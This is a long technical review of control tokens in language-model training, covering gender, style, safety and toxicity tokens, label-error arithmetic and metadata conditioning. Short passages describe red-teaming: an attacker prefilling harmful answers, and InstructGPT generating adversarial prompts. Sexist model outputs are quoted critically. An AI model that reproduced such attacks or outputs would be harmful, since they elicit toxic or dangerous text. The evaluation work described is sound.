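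| Token | Gendered words in the replies | Male words, % of gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, feminine | 1,158 | 18.22 |
| ABOUT:feminine | 1,151 | 19.72 |
| TO:feminine | 246 | 48.0 |
| AS:feminine | 227 | 51.0 |
| Word list, masculine | 1,459 | 94.8 |
| ABOUT:masculine | 800 | 91.62 |
| TO:masculine | 372 | 75.0 |
| AS:masculine | 402 | 71.6 |

The ABOUT tokens work almost as well as the word-list tokens, even though the count uses a word list, which favours the word-list tokens. With the TO and AS tokens, the models use far fewer gendered words, and the feminine tokens give a nearly even split between masculine and feminine words.

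The researchers conclude that word lists miss much of how gender affects language. Women talk about men, so a model that speaks convincingly as a woman will use plenty of male words. In the ConvAI2 data, fewer than half of the gendered words in lines by female speakers are female, and in the film subtitles only a third are. By that standard, 51.0% is about right for a good AS:feminine token. Evidence also suggests that a classifier can detect gender from words outside the lists. When the researchers removed all gendered words and names from the Wikipedia biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text, accuracy fell only from 82% to 73%.

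But a token trained on nearly random labels could also produce an even split, and the labels for speaker and addressee were probably close to random, given how poorly the classifier did on ordinary conversation. We can't tell from the word count which explanation is right. A better test would have been to ask people to guess from the replies whether a man or a woman was speaking, but the paper reports no such test.

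The paper prints three sample replies for each token. Under AS:feminine, the model answers a dog owner with "Awwww, that sounds wonderful", and under AS:masculine it encourages someone with "You can do it bro!" Most of the other AS samples could come from anyone. The two that sound gendered are stereotypes, as one should expect when the classifier can recognise a woman's writing only by what is typical of women in its data.

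The harshest stereotypes appear under ABOUT:feminine. When someone asks whether being vegan means not wanting to be a superhero, the model generates "She's a girl. She can't be a superhero!!!" When someone else suggests making friends in a club, it generates "the problem is she's a girl". Neither person had mentioned a girl. Better labels would not have prevented these replies, because they are about a girl, as the token specifies. The token steers the model toward the remarks Reddit users make about women, some of which contain similar stereotypes.

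### How label errors limit a token

If a model learns its training data perfectly, the text it generates under each token will have the same mix of attributes as the training texts labelled with that token. If a third of the texts labelled "rude" are polite, a third of what the model writes under "rude" will be polite too. The share of a token's training texts that are correctly labelled is therefore the upper limit on how often the token can produce the attribute it names.

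This ceiling can be surprisingly low. Suppose that 10% of the training texts are bad in some way, and that the labeller recognises 80% of the bad texts and 80% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 texts, it sorts them like this:

| | Labelled "bad" | Labelled "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good texts | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All texts | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 texts labelled "bad" are bad, so a user who asks for bad text gets it 31% of the time. Of the 740 labelled "good", 20 are bad, so a user who asks for good text gets it 97.3% of the time. The labeller is equally accurate on both classes, but there are so many more good texts that its mistakes about them outnumber the bad texts it finds. Asking for a common good class therefore works better than asking for a rare bad one.

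In general, if b is the share of bad texts, s the share of bad texts that the labeller catches and g the share of good texts that it passes, then

bad share under "bad" = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − g))

bad share under "good" = b × (1 − s) / (b × (1 − s) + (1 − b) × g)

Each of the two kinds of labelling error mainly harms a different token. In the next table, the share of bad texts stays at 10% and the labeller improves on one class at a time.

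| The labeller recognises | Bad text under "bad" | Bad text under "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of bad texts, 80% of good texts | 31% | 2.7% |
| 99% of bad texts, 80% of good texts | 35% | 0.14% |
| 80% of bad texts, 99% of good texts | 90% | 2.2% |

Someone who only ever wants good text should use a labeller that misses as little bad text as possible, even if it labels a lot of good text "bad". However, the model then no longer learns from those mislabelled texts what to write under "good". If the errors follow a pattern, as with toxicity classifiers that react to dialect, the model will write less of whatever triggers them.

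As with the rules for film reviews, checking the output with the same classifier that assigned the labels hides these errors, and a perfectly fitted model would score perfectly on this check under either token. The ceiling also applies only to random sampling, and beam search can give results above or below it.

On ConvAI2, the gender classifier correctly labelled 65.7% of lines by female speakers and 44% of those by male speakers. If it was equally accurate on Reddit, and men and women wrote equal amounts there, women wrote 54% of the text labelled AS:feminine and 44% of the text labelled AS:masculine. The male share of gendered words differs by about 21 percentage points between the two tokens, which is more than this ten-point difference in authorship could produce even if men used only male words and women only female ones. The classifier must have sorted largely by the words themselves,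 treating "bro" as a sign of a male speaker. This inference rests on an unchecked assumption about Reddit, but it favours the view that the labels were weak. The AS tokens control something beyond the count of listed words, but it is probably closer to the patterns the classifier learned to associate with each gender than to how men and women actually talk.

### 217 styles from a labeller that is usually wrong

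A classifier with very low accuracy can still produce useful tokens. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) used 217 styles, from "Sympathetic" and "Scholarly" to "Cruel". The only examples with style labels were conversations about photographs, in which each crowdworker wrote in an assigned style. A chatbot trained on these talked about pictures that its partner couldn't see, so the researchers used them only to train a classifier, which then labelled four datasets of ordinary conversation. On test examples, the classifier named the right style 13.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

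The labels still made sense in aggregate. The most common label in conversations about Wikipedia articles was "Knowledgeable", which was given to 17.5% of the remarks. Among people who had been told to respond with empathy, the most common was "Sympathetic".

Smith and colleagues then trained a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on these conversations, with a token for the style of each reply added after the conversation so far. Crowdworkers chatted with it and picked its style from five options. They were right 41.3% of the time when every training example had carried a token, and 34.9% when three quarters had. For a chatbot trained without tokens, they were right 14.2% of the time, somewhat below the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbot trained with tokens on three quarters of its examples sounded less human when given a style, scoring 3.77 out of 5 compared with 4.10 without one. Ratings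 for empathy, relevance and engagement did not change significantly.

Labels that are wrong 87% of the time can still have this effect because the token only requires that texts with a given label be more likely than others to have that style. If all the styles were equally common, a text labelled "Angry" would be about 28 times as likely to be angry as a text picked at random. Many of the mistakes are probably also near misses. The list includes "Kind", "Caring", "Compassionate" and "Warm", and people choosing among five styles would rarely notice if the classifier had mixed these up.

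A model that has learned to rely on a control token does worse with very inaccurate labels than with no token. Smith and colleagues measured how well the chatbot trained with a style token on every example predicted human replies. Its perplexity was 10.29 without a style token and 9.34 with the label a classifier gave the reply. A second classifier, which had to predict the reply's style from the previous remark alone, was right 2.1% of the time, and its labels raised the perplexity to 11.30.

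These tokens were limited by more than label errors. When Smith and colleagues requested every style equally often, the classifier recognised the requested style in 14.0% of the replies. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so a model that fit those labels perfectly would have scored 100%, even if the labels were wrong. The model had learned only part of the relationship between labels and text, or beam search had lost what it learned by favouring generic replies. Given the style "Frightening", for example, the chatbot warmly agreed that people need to be happy with themselves before a relationship.

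A classifier can also steer generation directly, by adjusting the model's internal activity at each word towards the wanted style. In the same study, this method reached the requested style 1.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for control tokens under the same conditions. It took 45.6 seconds per reply, while the tokens took 1.7 seconds.

### Safe, calm and cruel chatbots

Xu and colleagues used a classifier to mark each reply in a large set of Reddit conversations as safe or unsafe, then trained a 400-million-parameter chatbot on the tagged data. They also trained a chatbot with style tokens, following Smith and colleagues. An offensive-language classifier then scored the chatbots' replies to Reddit conversations.

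| Token | Replies flagged as offensive, % |
|---|---|
| Calm | 3.8 |
| Cheerful | 4.9 |
| Safe | 6.1 |
| None | 16.1 |
| Unsafe | 74.4 |
| Hostile | 81.4 |
| Cruel | 85.9 |

The classifier flags 16.5% of the human replies in these conversations as unsafe. Safe replies are therefore more common, and the safety tokens show the asymmetry expected from the arithmetic. About 94% of the replies generated under "Safe" are classified as safe, while 74% of those under "Unsafe" are classified as unsafe. "Calm" does better than "Safe", perhaps because few calm replies are near the borderline. These results come from a classifier, and the models learned from classifiers' labels. Xu and colleagues warn that people may judge the replies differently.

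In one test, Xu and colleagues took 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and asked human judges about each model's next reply. The judges accepted 62.2% of the replies generated without a token, 60.0% of the "Calm" ones and 21.1% of the "Hostile" ones. The "Calm" token no longer improved the chatbot's replies, though the "Hostile" token still made them worse. The published results don't include the "Safe" token in this test.

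Provocation makes bad replies more common, which by itself weakens a token for good ones. If half of the replies are bad instead of a tenth, the labeller in the worked example leaves 20% bad text under "good". That is still much better than 50%, so label errors of this size don't explain why "Calm" failed to help at all. Safety labels did help when used in other ways. The judges accepted 55.0% of the replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot of Xu and colleagues. They accepted 87.2% when the chatbot changed the subject whenever a safety classifier found something unsafe in the conversation, and 75.6% when such changes of subject were put into the training data and no classifier was used afterwards. The comparison is loose, because the "Calm" chatbot was smaller and got its labels from the style classifier. Even so, the safety labels evidently held useful information that a style token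 did not bring out under provocation.

Xu and colleagues also added safety tokens to the larger chatbot, but only during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. The share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations fell from 10.0% to 8.0%, which they did not consider a large improvement. A likely reason is the low base rate of bad replies in the fine-tuning data. Crowdworkers wrote the chatbot's usual fine-tuning conversations under instructions to avoid toxic language, and the classifier flags only 3.9% of the human replies in ConvAI2, one of these datasets. If 3.9% of the replies are in fact bad, only 14% of those that the labeller in the worked example marks as bad would be marked correctly. The model would then train on almost the same kind of text under both tokens and learn little difference between them.

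On the same measure, the word-list token for no gendered words did better, cutting flagged replies from 10.0% to 5.3%. The share of replies with a male word fell from 10.4% to 4.4%, and the share with a female word fell from 2.7% to 1.5%. People liked talking to this chatbot exactly as much as to the original. Matching a text against a word list shows without error which of the listed words it contains, so the model's training labels were accurate. However, those labels did not mark offensiveness, and the drop in offensive replies was a by-product. The improvement also disappeared when the chatbot was provoked, with judges accepting 55.6% of its replies, practically the same as without the token.

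### An audit of a recent labeller

Rare classes are still hard to label. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) built a classifier that scores web documents for safety on six levels, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and also marked harmful text with a special token. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this classifier to their own training data, then checked it by having Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, relabel some of the flagged documents.

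Of 975 documents that the classifier had put at level 5, Claude confirmed the label for 2.7%. It judged 61% to be benign, at level 0 or 1, and placed the rest in between. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, lists of piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, safety data sheets and source code. Claude also gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had put at level 3 and 98% of those at level 4. Claude can be wrong too, and the line between levels 4 and 5 is a matter of judgement, but labelling source code as severe harm is clearly an error.

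The classifier put 1.0% of all documents at level 5. If 97.3% of those did not belong there, it wrongly gave the top score to just under 1% of the documents that were not severe. Even at that low error rate, nearly all of its level 5 labels would be wrong, because severely harmful documents are so rare.

The false alarms mattered little for Minder and colleagues, who used the scores to choose documents for short first-person reflections on the content, written by another model and inserted into the text. They deliberately added them to many benign documents as well. The same errors would matter more for a control token, because by Claude's standard, a model trained with a token for level 5 would produce severely harmful text only 2.7% of the time when given that token, and benign text most of the time.

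For a token meant to produce safe text, the important figure is how much harmful text the classifier missed. The audit can't measure this because Minder and colleagues sampled only documents at level 3 or above.

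## Where the control token goes, and how much of the data carries it

Even with good labels, developers must decide where to put the token, how much text it should describe and how many texts should have one. Sennrich and colleagues tagged a random half of their labelled sentences, while every CTRL training sequence began with a code. More recent experiments measure the effects of these choices in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text.

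### Tagging most of the data, then none of it

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) labels texts by source, as CTRL does, but mainly to improve the model for people who never set a token. In its method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), each document starts with the domain of the website it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without the domain.

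A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same model trained on plain text averaged 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo needed a third less data. One point is a small gain, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. But when they repeated the last tenth of the plain training with three different samples of data, the average varied by only about 0.1. MeCo also led by 0.2 to 1.1 points at three other model sizes and on two other datasets.

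They then varied the mixture of tagged and plain text. All of these models took the tests without a token.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain text only | 55.7 |
| Tagged text only | 50.3 |
| 90% tagged and 10% plain, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| 90% tagged, then 10% plain (MeCo) | 56.7 |

The model trained only on tagged text learned p(x | c) for many domains c, but it never saw a document without a tag, so nothing in its training determined what it should predict for a plain prompt. Two of the ten tests account for about three quarters of the drop. On one of them, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 42.7 to 28.8, not far above guessing. A little plain text at the end of training prevents this, and more doesn't help further. The average score was 56.8 with 20% plain text and 56.2 with 30%.

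The domains still worked as control tokens after the plain phase. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, then again after en.wikipedia.org, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. The Wikipedia domain made both models' texts less toxic, but it had more effect on MeCo. With the domain, MeCo's texts were several times less toxic than those the plain model wrote without one. The plain model presumably responded to the domain because its ordinary training text contained web addresses. This is an easy test, however, because the domain also sets the topic and genre, and encyclopaedia articles are seldom abusive. It doesn't show whether the token would make a political argument more civil.

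The domain doesn't have to be real. Gao and colleagues made one up for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the plain model's barely changed. A badly chosen domain can lower the score. On common-sense questions asked without worked examples, MeCo scored 54.7 with no domain, 60.9 with a trivia site's domain and 53.6 with the domain of the message board 4chan.

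Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on a different dataset, averaged 46.7 with or without the method. They suggest that differences in datasets, models or test software may explain why. Putting full web addresses on 90% of the documents, with the plain 10% mixed in throughout, did raise the average to 47.8, and that model matched ordinary training with 40% less data. Source labels can probably speed up training, but the evidence for saving the plain text until the end is much weaker, since it is a difference of 0.3 points in single runs.

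### When nobody sets the token

The gain to 47.8 came from prompts with five solved examples before the question. When the prompt was the question alone, the model with web addresses and the plain one scored almost the same, 46.9 and 46.7.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues had already found this dependence on prompt length in artificial languages (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2025). Each of their grammars turns a starting symbol into a long string in five steps, replacing every symbol with two or three others at each step. Each step uses one of two sets of rules, which makes 32 (2⁵) possible grammars. A text's control tokens indicate which set was used at the first step, the first three steps or all five. Half of the training texts carried these tokens, and the rest had blanks in their place.

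The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a text, with blanks instead of tokens, and had it write the rest. The table shows the percentage of finished texts that were grammatical.

| Steps revealed in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
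| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

With prompts of five symbols, the models trained with three or five tokens failed almost completely. With prompts of ten or more symbols, the model trained with three tokens beat the one trained without tokens by 2 to 6 points. The model trained with all five had no clear advantage at any length, so the benefit for long prompts depends on the tokens not containing too much information.

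Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the hidden source, then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) × p(y | x, j)

The first factor is an inference about which source the prompt comes from, and the second is a continuation in the style of that source. A tagged text trains only the second factor, because the token already identifies the source. Suppose a prompt could come from a medical site, where the right next word has a probability of 90%, or from a fashion blog, where it has a probability of 10%. A model that has learned to infer the source from a short prompt might give the medical site a probability of 80%, which gives the right word 74%. A model trained with tokens that has not learned to do this would give each source 50%, and the right word 50%. After a long prompt, both models can easily identify the source, and the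 one trained with tokens can predict better because it has learned the second factor better.

Higuchi and colleagues found support for this explanation by training small classifiers to recover the rule sets from a model's internal activity. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five tokens, and by 50 symbols the gap to the untagged model had largely closed. But five symbols into a text, all four models predicted the next symbol equally well, with a loss of about 0.887, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. If some of them couldn't infer the source, they should have done worse. The researchers attribute the equal average loss to a trade-off between the two factors, but these would have to cancel almost exactly at every position they measured.

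Half of the texts in this experiment had no informative token, five times the share in MeCo, and the models still failed on short prompts. Adding plain text to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work well without a token. One way around the problem is to always include the token, as Xu and colleagues did when they set theirs to "no gendered words" for every reply.

### Before the text, after it or outside it

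A control token can steer only the text generated after it, so it can go at the end of the input, as in the politeness and gender experiments, but not at the end of the output. If the token comes after the text it describes, the model learns to label text instead of generating text with the requested attribute.

Learning to label text might still be useful as a training exercise. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two label positions on nine tests, again using models with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave the models no label during the tests. Plain training scored 46.7.

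| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Educational quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Educational quality, two-digit score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Labels placed before the text helped only if they were detailed. Models trained with the web address or the two-digit quality score there matched plain training with 40% less data. Labels placed after the text reduced the data needed by 20% at best. In that position, a three-level quality label worked better than the two-digit score, which the model had learned to predict very accurately. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the model learned this task at the expense of others, and they did measure less information about a document's topic in the model's internal activity.

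These differences are small, and a control experiment makes them harder to interpret. Putting the same five new symbols in front of every document raised the score to 47.1, although the symbols carried no information about the text. The researchers found that the model's attention to these symbols varied with the quality of the document, and think it had learned on its own to use them to represent quality. So part of the gain from a quality label may not depend on the information in the label.

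The model can also be trained to predict a token placed in front of the text. Gao and colleagues left the domain out of the loss because including it had slightly lowered the scores in early trials. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes first training the model to predict a line giving each text's type, language, field and source, then dropping that line from the loss, assuming the model had by then learned to use it.

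If a model has learned p(c) as well as p(x | c), it can generate its own token when the user doesn't provide one. If it draws a token from p(c) and then a text from p(x | c), each text x has the same probability p(x) as it would without tokens.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of documents to keep a model's output varied. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions usually narrows what it writes about, because instruction data are much less varied than the web. Springer and colleagues put a short description of each pretraining document's topic, genre, characters and so on in front of it, and trained the model to predict both the description and the document. In fine-tuning, they left the description out of the loss so that the model would learn new ways of answering without changing which descriptions it chose. The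 finished model writes a description, then an answer that matches it. When asked for stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety that ordinary fine-tuning had opened.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, moved the control out of the text. Their model has a separate encoder that takes a list of features, from a vocabulary of 844, that the next passage should or should not have. The part of the network that writes the text receives the encoder's output but cannot change it, which is meant to stop the text from overriding the control. This model also learns to predict the features of the next passage, and it uses those predictions when the user sets no features.

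### A score, a symbol or a sentence

The wording of the token hardly seems to matter for speeding up training. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. Short topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6. Keeping only the ending of the domain, such as "org", lowered it to 56.2. The token evidently has to group similar documents finely enough, but it doesn't have to mean anything. Steering does require a meaningful token, because a user couldn't guess the random string for a trivia site or invent a new one.

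Labels that steer well do not always speed up training. In experiments by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, fixed categories for topic and format gave no gain when the model was tested without them, but setting the right ones raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.5. The benefits of labels also do not simply add up, since putting a quality score next to the web address cancelled the address's benefit and left the model at 46.1.

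In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared numeric scores with written instructions as control tokens for toxicity. They cut their data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier. They treated the 4.1% of samples that scored 0.5 or more as toxic and the 35% that scored below 0.1 as non-toxic. They trained one set of models with "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1" in front of many of these samples, and another set with phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post". They added nothing to the samples that scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

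Each model then generated 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts, and the researchers counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. Compared with untagged models, the non-toxic score cut this number by 54% and the non-toxic instruction by 61%, averaged over four pairs of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones, without tokens, cut it by 17%. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reduction was 69.5% for the instruction and 19.6% for replacement.

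Nearly all of the benefit depended on setting the token. Setting it accounted for 43 percentage points of the reduction with scores and 54 points with instructions. Without it, the same models achieved reductions of about 11% and 7%, respectively. Replacing the toxic text would have worked better for someone who never intends to set a token.

The advantage of instructions over scores is less certain, because the non-toxic instruction was on 31% of the samples and the non-toxic score on only 17%. Still, the score did no better in a smaller trial that put it on more of the data. Replacing the two fixed scores with exact ones such as 0.67 shrank the reduction in toxicity in that trial from 36% to 7%. Each exact score marks only a small part of the data, so the model has few examples to learn its meaning from.

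### How much text one token describes

A label for a long document can be wrong for most of its passages. A novel may have only one abusive chapter, for instance. In one of the book collections used by Prabhumoye and colleagues, 18% of the 2,000-token samples counted as toxic. Removing whole documents that scored above 0.5 for toxicity reduced the number of prompts with a toxic continuation by 4.6%, while removing samples that scored above 0.5 reduced it by 16%. The comparison slightly favours samples, because the researchers replaced the removed samples with clean text but did not replace the removed documents. The experiment tested filtering, but control tokens depend on the same labels.

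Smaller units also let the control change partway through a text. Castillo and colleagues give each passage of 128 tokens its own features. They did not use shorter passages because those would have taken more memory and training time. Other researchers have used units as small as a single sentence, marking each one good or bad.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares safety labels inserted every 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, small models trained with labels every 100 words continued the harmful answer 21% of the time. The rate rose to 27% with labels every 200 words and 39% with labels every 300, but fell to 33% with labels every 1,000.

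## Tagging toxic and unsafe text in pretraining

The argument for tagging abusive or dangerous text is that a model can learn useful things from it if a token marks it as bad. Developers who can label such text can also delete it, which seems the simpler way to stop a model from imitating it.

In theory, deleting data labelled "bad" and tagging it should produce the same output. A model that perfectly learns the data left after deletion will learn p(x | good). A model that perfectly learns the tagged data will learn both p(x | good) and p(x | bad), so under the "good" token it will have the same output distribution as the first model. Any advantage of tagging must therefore come from the limits of real data and real models.

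One limit of filtering is that it reduces the supply of training text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.2 left 85% of a large web corpus, while a threshold of 0.1 left 57% and a threshold of 0.05 left 22%. If documents are tagged instead of deleted, the model can still learn grammar and facts from them, even when the labeller was wrong.

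Filtering also makes a model's response to abusive or dangerous prompts unpredictable, because a model trained only on clean text has never seen what follows an insult or a dangerous request. A model trained on unfiltered text with a control token on every sentence has seen many clean sentences that follow abusive ones. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue for keeping undesirable text in the data because filtering it out can make a model less capable and less robust, and can amplify social biases.

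### Toxicity tokens in GPT-2

An early test of toxicity tokens was discouraging. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI had pretrained on web text. They trained one copy further on about 150,000 random web documents, each starting with a token that marked it as toxic or non-toxic. They trained another copy, without tokens, on about the same number of documents from the least toxic 2% of the collection.

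The test prompts were the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web. Perspective rated about 22,000 of them as toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and the tagged model had the non-toxic token in front of the prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Because only the worst continuation for each prompt counts, a model whose output is nearly always non-toxic can still score badly. The table also shows, in brackets, how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

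| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 (33%) | 0.75 (88%) | 0.51 (48%) |
| Further training with tokens | 0.42 (26%) | 0.73 (84%) | 0.49 (44%) |
| Further training on clean text | 0.30 (9%) | 0.57 (59%) | 0.37 (23%) |

The token hardly helped. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs worked at least as well, with scores of 0.42, 0.68 and 0.48. The token also preserved fluency no better than training on clean text did. Perplexity on ordinary web text was 18.04 for GPT-2, 18.91 with the token and 18.57 after training on clean text.

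The first column can be converted into a rate for individual texts. If 33% of batches of 25 contain at least one toxic text, about 1.6% of all texts are toxic. The same calculation gives 1.2% with the token and 0.4% after clean training, so the token removed about a quarter of the toxic texts and clean training removed about three quarters.

But the comparison between tagging and deletion was unfair, because the two methods used very different toxicity cutoffs. No document in the clean set scored above 0.032. The most toxic 2% of the collection began at a score of about 0.5, so if Gehman and colleagues used that cutoff for their tokens, as they did for prompts, about 98% of the tagged documents carried the non-toxic token. Under the reweighting formula, a token on 98% of the data can make a text at most 2% more frequent. Training under that token is nearly the same as ordinary training without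 the most toxic 2% of documents, and many abusive sentences must have been in documents that were mild overall.

### A token before every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained models with the same architecture as the small GPT-2 from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with labels from the beginning. They trained a separate set of models for each of three tasks: writing text that isn't toxic, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. The labels came from a toxicity classifier, a program that detects personal information and a style checker, respectively.

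They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the labels:

- **Filtering** drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the others until the model has seen 3.32 billion tokens.
- **Conditional training** keeps all the text and tags it.
- **Unlikelihood training** trains normally on good sentences, but on bad ones it pushes the probability of each word down.
- **Reward-weighted regression** keeps all the text and gives sentences with better scores more weight in the loss.
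- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

In conditional training, every sentence sᵢ (or every line, for code) has its own token cᵢ in front of it, and the model learns to maximise

log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

The token is "good" if the sentence meets a threshold and "bad" otherwise. For personal information and code style, one violation made a sentence or line bad. For toxicity, a sentence was bad if the classifier assigned it a probability of being toxic above 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800. Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose the one that best balanced clean output and general ability. They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability.

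The model learns to predict the control tokens along with the rest of the text, so it could finish a good sentence, write the "bad" token and continue with bad text. To prevent this, the program starts each text with the "good" token and sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero at every step. In the tests of toxicity and personal information, it also blocked further "good" tokens, so the first one had to steer all the later sentences.

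Across 4,096 texts generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, a 92% reduction. The classifier used to score these texts had also labelled the training data.

Filtering came first or second for clean output in all three tasks, and beat conditional training on code style. However, it reduced general ability more than any other method in two tasks, personal information and code. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method that, in all three tasks, no other method beat on both clean output and general ability. The two weighted methods did poorly, and unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity.

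The tagged models did slightly better than the ordinary ones on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and after fine-tuning they came closest to the ordinary models on a set of language-understanding tests. But their texts were less varied. They also did worse than the ordinary models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic checks, where filtering and both weighted methods equalled or beat tagging. Only filtering caught up with ordinary training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. One possible reason tagging did worse, which Korbak and colleagues did not test, is that nearly every line of the training code had a token in front of it, while the programs written for HumanEval had a single "good" token at the start.

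They also used another language model, InstructGPT, to attack the models. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four earlier prompts, favouring those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones. After ten rounds, the tagged models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times lower than the ordinary models'. But the scores for every method kept rising without levelling off, so the experiment doesn't show how much higher a more persistent attacker could push them.

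The results are less reassuring for the individual prompts that drew the highest scores. For toxicity, the worst prompt led to an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, a list of five example email addresses led to an average score of 0.058 from the tagged model, while the worst prompt for the ordinary model led to only 0.036.

### Why the tokens worked better in 2023

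The two studies used different measures, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap between a 92% reduction and a reduction of about a quarter. There are several other possible explanations, some with better evidence than others.

Korbak and colleagues tried tagging whole documents, as earlier researchers had, but report that tagging single sentences worked "substantially better". They give no figures for this, but errors in the labels for long documents would explain it. They also found that early tagging worked better than late tagging.

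No one has tested whether the other differences explain the gap between these studies. The strict threshold made the "good" sentences much cleaner than an average sentence, which should strengthen the token, but no one has applied a similarly strict threshold to the GPT-2 documents. Blocking the "bad" token may also matter, but Korbak and colleagues report no results without blocking it. The studies also used different training texts and toxicity classifiers.

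Prabhumoye and colleagues more than halved the number of prompts with a toxic continuation. Each of their tokens described a passage much longer than a sentence, so tagging single sentences can't be essential. Their experiments and those of Korbak and colleagues both used a strict standard for clean text and tagged a large amount of text during pretraining. Prabhumoye and colleagues also found that non-toxic tokens did much better than replacing toxic samples with clean ones, and their models kept their performance on five ordinary language tasks. This is the most direct evidence that tagging can beat deletion, provided that someone sets the token.

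### Adding the tokens late

Most developers pretrain a model on ordinary text and adjust its behaviour afterwards. To compare this order with tagging from the start, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training on ordinary text and trained them on tagged text for the remaining tokens, about 1.6 billion or 330 million.

For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. Early tagging also made the models harder to attack. It took ten rounds of attacks to make the score of the model with tags throughout as bad as a late-tagged model's score after one round.

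Two things make this comparison less clear. The late models saw less tagged text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from that of having more labels. They also had to learn two new tokens midway through training. Korbak and colleagues gave these tokens average embeddings to ease the change, but performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run.

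Tagging all of the data may not be necessary. Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, and Korbak and colleagues cite its technical report as showing good results when only a fraction of the pretraining data was tagged. Tagging only a fraction would also leave the model plenty of plain text, which MeCo showed is important for handling prompts without a token. But according to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, Google identified toxic text with Perspective without disclosing the threshold or the length of the passages it scored, and described the control tokens too briefly to reproduce. PaLM 2 is evidence that a major developer found the method practical, but it adds little evidence about how well the method works.

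### A token for the model to predict

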